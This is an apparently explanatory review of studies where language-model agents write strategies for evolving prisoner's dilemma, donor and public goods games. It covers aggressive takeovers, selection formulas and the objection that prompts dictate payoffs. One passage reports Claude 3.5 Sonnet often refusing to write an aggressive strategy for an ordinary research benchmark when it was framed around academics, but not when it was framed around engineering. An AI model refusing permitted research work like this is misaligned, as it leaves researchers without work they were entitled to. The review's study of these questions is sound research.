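Errors increased aggressive takeovers in all twelve combinations, because players could no longer tell an accident from an attack. The hardest test combined errors with a starting group in which eight of the twelve players were aggressive, so aggressive players would take over in 67 percent of runs by chance. They took over in 52 to 77 percent of runs, depending on the combination. The paper reports two combinations above 67 percent, but its results include three, all from Gemini models.

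The February version of the study with hundreds of agents concluded that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes when agents put their own gain first. Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges that this seems to conflict with the replication and suggests that the selection process or population size could explain the difference. The number of players in each game is a more likely explanation. In the public goods simulations, contributions almost disappeared when the group size changed but the population stayed at 512. According to *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, a larger population should in theory help cooperation, at least in two-player games.

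GPT-5.4 Mini had the fewest aggressive takeovers in the prisoner's dilemma study, but its selfish strategies dominated the 64-player public goods game in the other study. A model's record in one game can therefore be a poor guide to its effect in another.

### Who is selected, and for what

These simulations differ from the constitution studies in two ways. Selection acts on individuals, and it rewards what they earn. Suppose that g players in a group of n always change their behaviour together. For each unit that one of them contributes, the g players together get back:

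g × m / n

If selection rewards earnings and no agent reacts, contributions should spread only when this value exceeds 1. The table applies the formula to the public goods designs.

| Design | Who changes together | Selected for | Return per unit contributed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, groups of 64 | One player | Own earnings | 0.03 | 4% of choices are contributions |
| Imitation, groups of 4 | One player | Own earnings | 0.50 | 63% of choices are contributions |
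| Two factions, m = 1.5 | Three of six | Faction's own score | 0.75 | Both factions near the maximum score |
| Two factions, hostile Red | Three of six | Red: Blue's failure; Blue: own score | 0.75 | Blue's score stays near 0.2 |
| Shared constitution, m = 1.5 | All six | Group's score | 1.50 | About 97% of tokens contributed |
| The same constitution, m = 0.75 | All six | No new selection | 0.75 | About 98% of tokens contributed |

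In the first two rows, the return is below 1, so contributions can last only if other players respond to them. Players respond effectively in small groups but hardly at all in large ones. In the faction runs of Kumar and colleagues, a faction also loses money by contributing, but the search selected for a score that penalised free-riding inside the faction. When the search selected Red for Blue's failure instead, Red had no reason to help fill the pool.

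Each unit contributed returns m units to the group, so a search that maximised group earnings would favour contributing when m is above 1 and withholding when it is below 1. The search by Niranjani and colleagues maximised a score at m = 1.5, where that goal agrees with maximising earnings. The resulting rules kept agents contributing at m = 0.75, even though the two goals conflict there.

Selecting a whole group can also protect rules that individuals would abandon. When Kumar and colleagues evolved C*, an agent could have gained by sabotaging a teammate, but the search gave all six agents one shared score and selected a rule against attacking.

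Punishment would face the same pressure. In the ten-token game, a contributor who leaves the punishing to the others ends the round with one more token than each of them. Under the Fermi rule with β = 1, a punisher who compares itself with that player has a 73 percent chance of copying it. A shared constitution avoids this decline in punishment because no agent can drop the punishment rule on its own.

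A direct test would be to give each of the six agents its own constitution and let agents copy whichever one earned the most tokens. If contributions collapsed, selection of the whole group would explain much of the evolved constitution's success. Voting needs a separate explanation, because in a game like Rehm's fishery a law passes if a majority approves it, regardless of the payoffs that follow.

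### Did the prompt decide the result?

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) objects that researchers tell the agents what is at stake. The donor game's prompt instructs each agent to maximise its units and adds that the best half will survive. Anagnou and Salge argue that the results therefore follow largely from the payoffs and reveal little about what the models would care about without them. Experiments on people also set payoffs, but researchers already know a lot about what people value outside the laboratory.

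A deployed purchasing agent may have instructions to get a good deal while its training also inclines it to help the supplier. Nobody has assigned a numerical payoff to either goal, so a game with explicit payoffs may be a poor guide to which one will prevail.

Anagnou and Salge define a norm by three behavioural conditions. Agents must behave alike, their reactions to one another must keep that behaviour in place, and similar groups must be able to settle on different behaviours. Researchers could test the second condition by removing the agents' means of affecting one another and checking whether the behaviour continues. Nobody has done this with the evolved public goods constitution. If agents still contributed everything without the option to punish, they would be following an instruction rather than maintaining a norm. Claude's donor games come closer to meeting the third condition,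 since the same prompt led to cooperation in some runs but not others.

The prompt cannot explain differences between models that received the same one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had the same goal and payoffs in the donor game, yet Claude became more generous over the generations and GPT-4o became less generous. The difference must therefore come from the models themselves. They could differ in their concern for others, but they could also differ in what they expect other agents to do or in their skill at writing strategies.

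The 2025 benchmark offers a clearer hint that training can override the stakes in a prompt. Willis and colleagues also presented the dilemma as an everyday situation, without game-theory terms. In one draft, academic researchers had to choose whether to share or hide their findings, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently refused to write an aggressive strategy. Refusals were no longer a problem when Willis and colleagues moved the same dilemma to commercial engineering. The stakes were similar, so the model was apparently reacting to what the behaviour would mean in each setting.

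Anagnou and Salge suggest comparing games that state a payoff with matched situations that leave the model to judge what matters, and comparing models before and after fine-tuning. In the donor game, a first step would be to remove the sentences about maximising units and surviving, and see whether Claude still becomes more generous.

The objection is weaker against the imitation studies, because a strategy that earns more will spread whether or not the model that wrote it tends to seek higher earnings. But the attitudes came from the prompts, and Willis and colleagues requested as many selfish strategies as collective ones. Their simulations therefore show which of the two spreads under competition, but not how often people would ask for a selfish agent.
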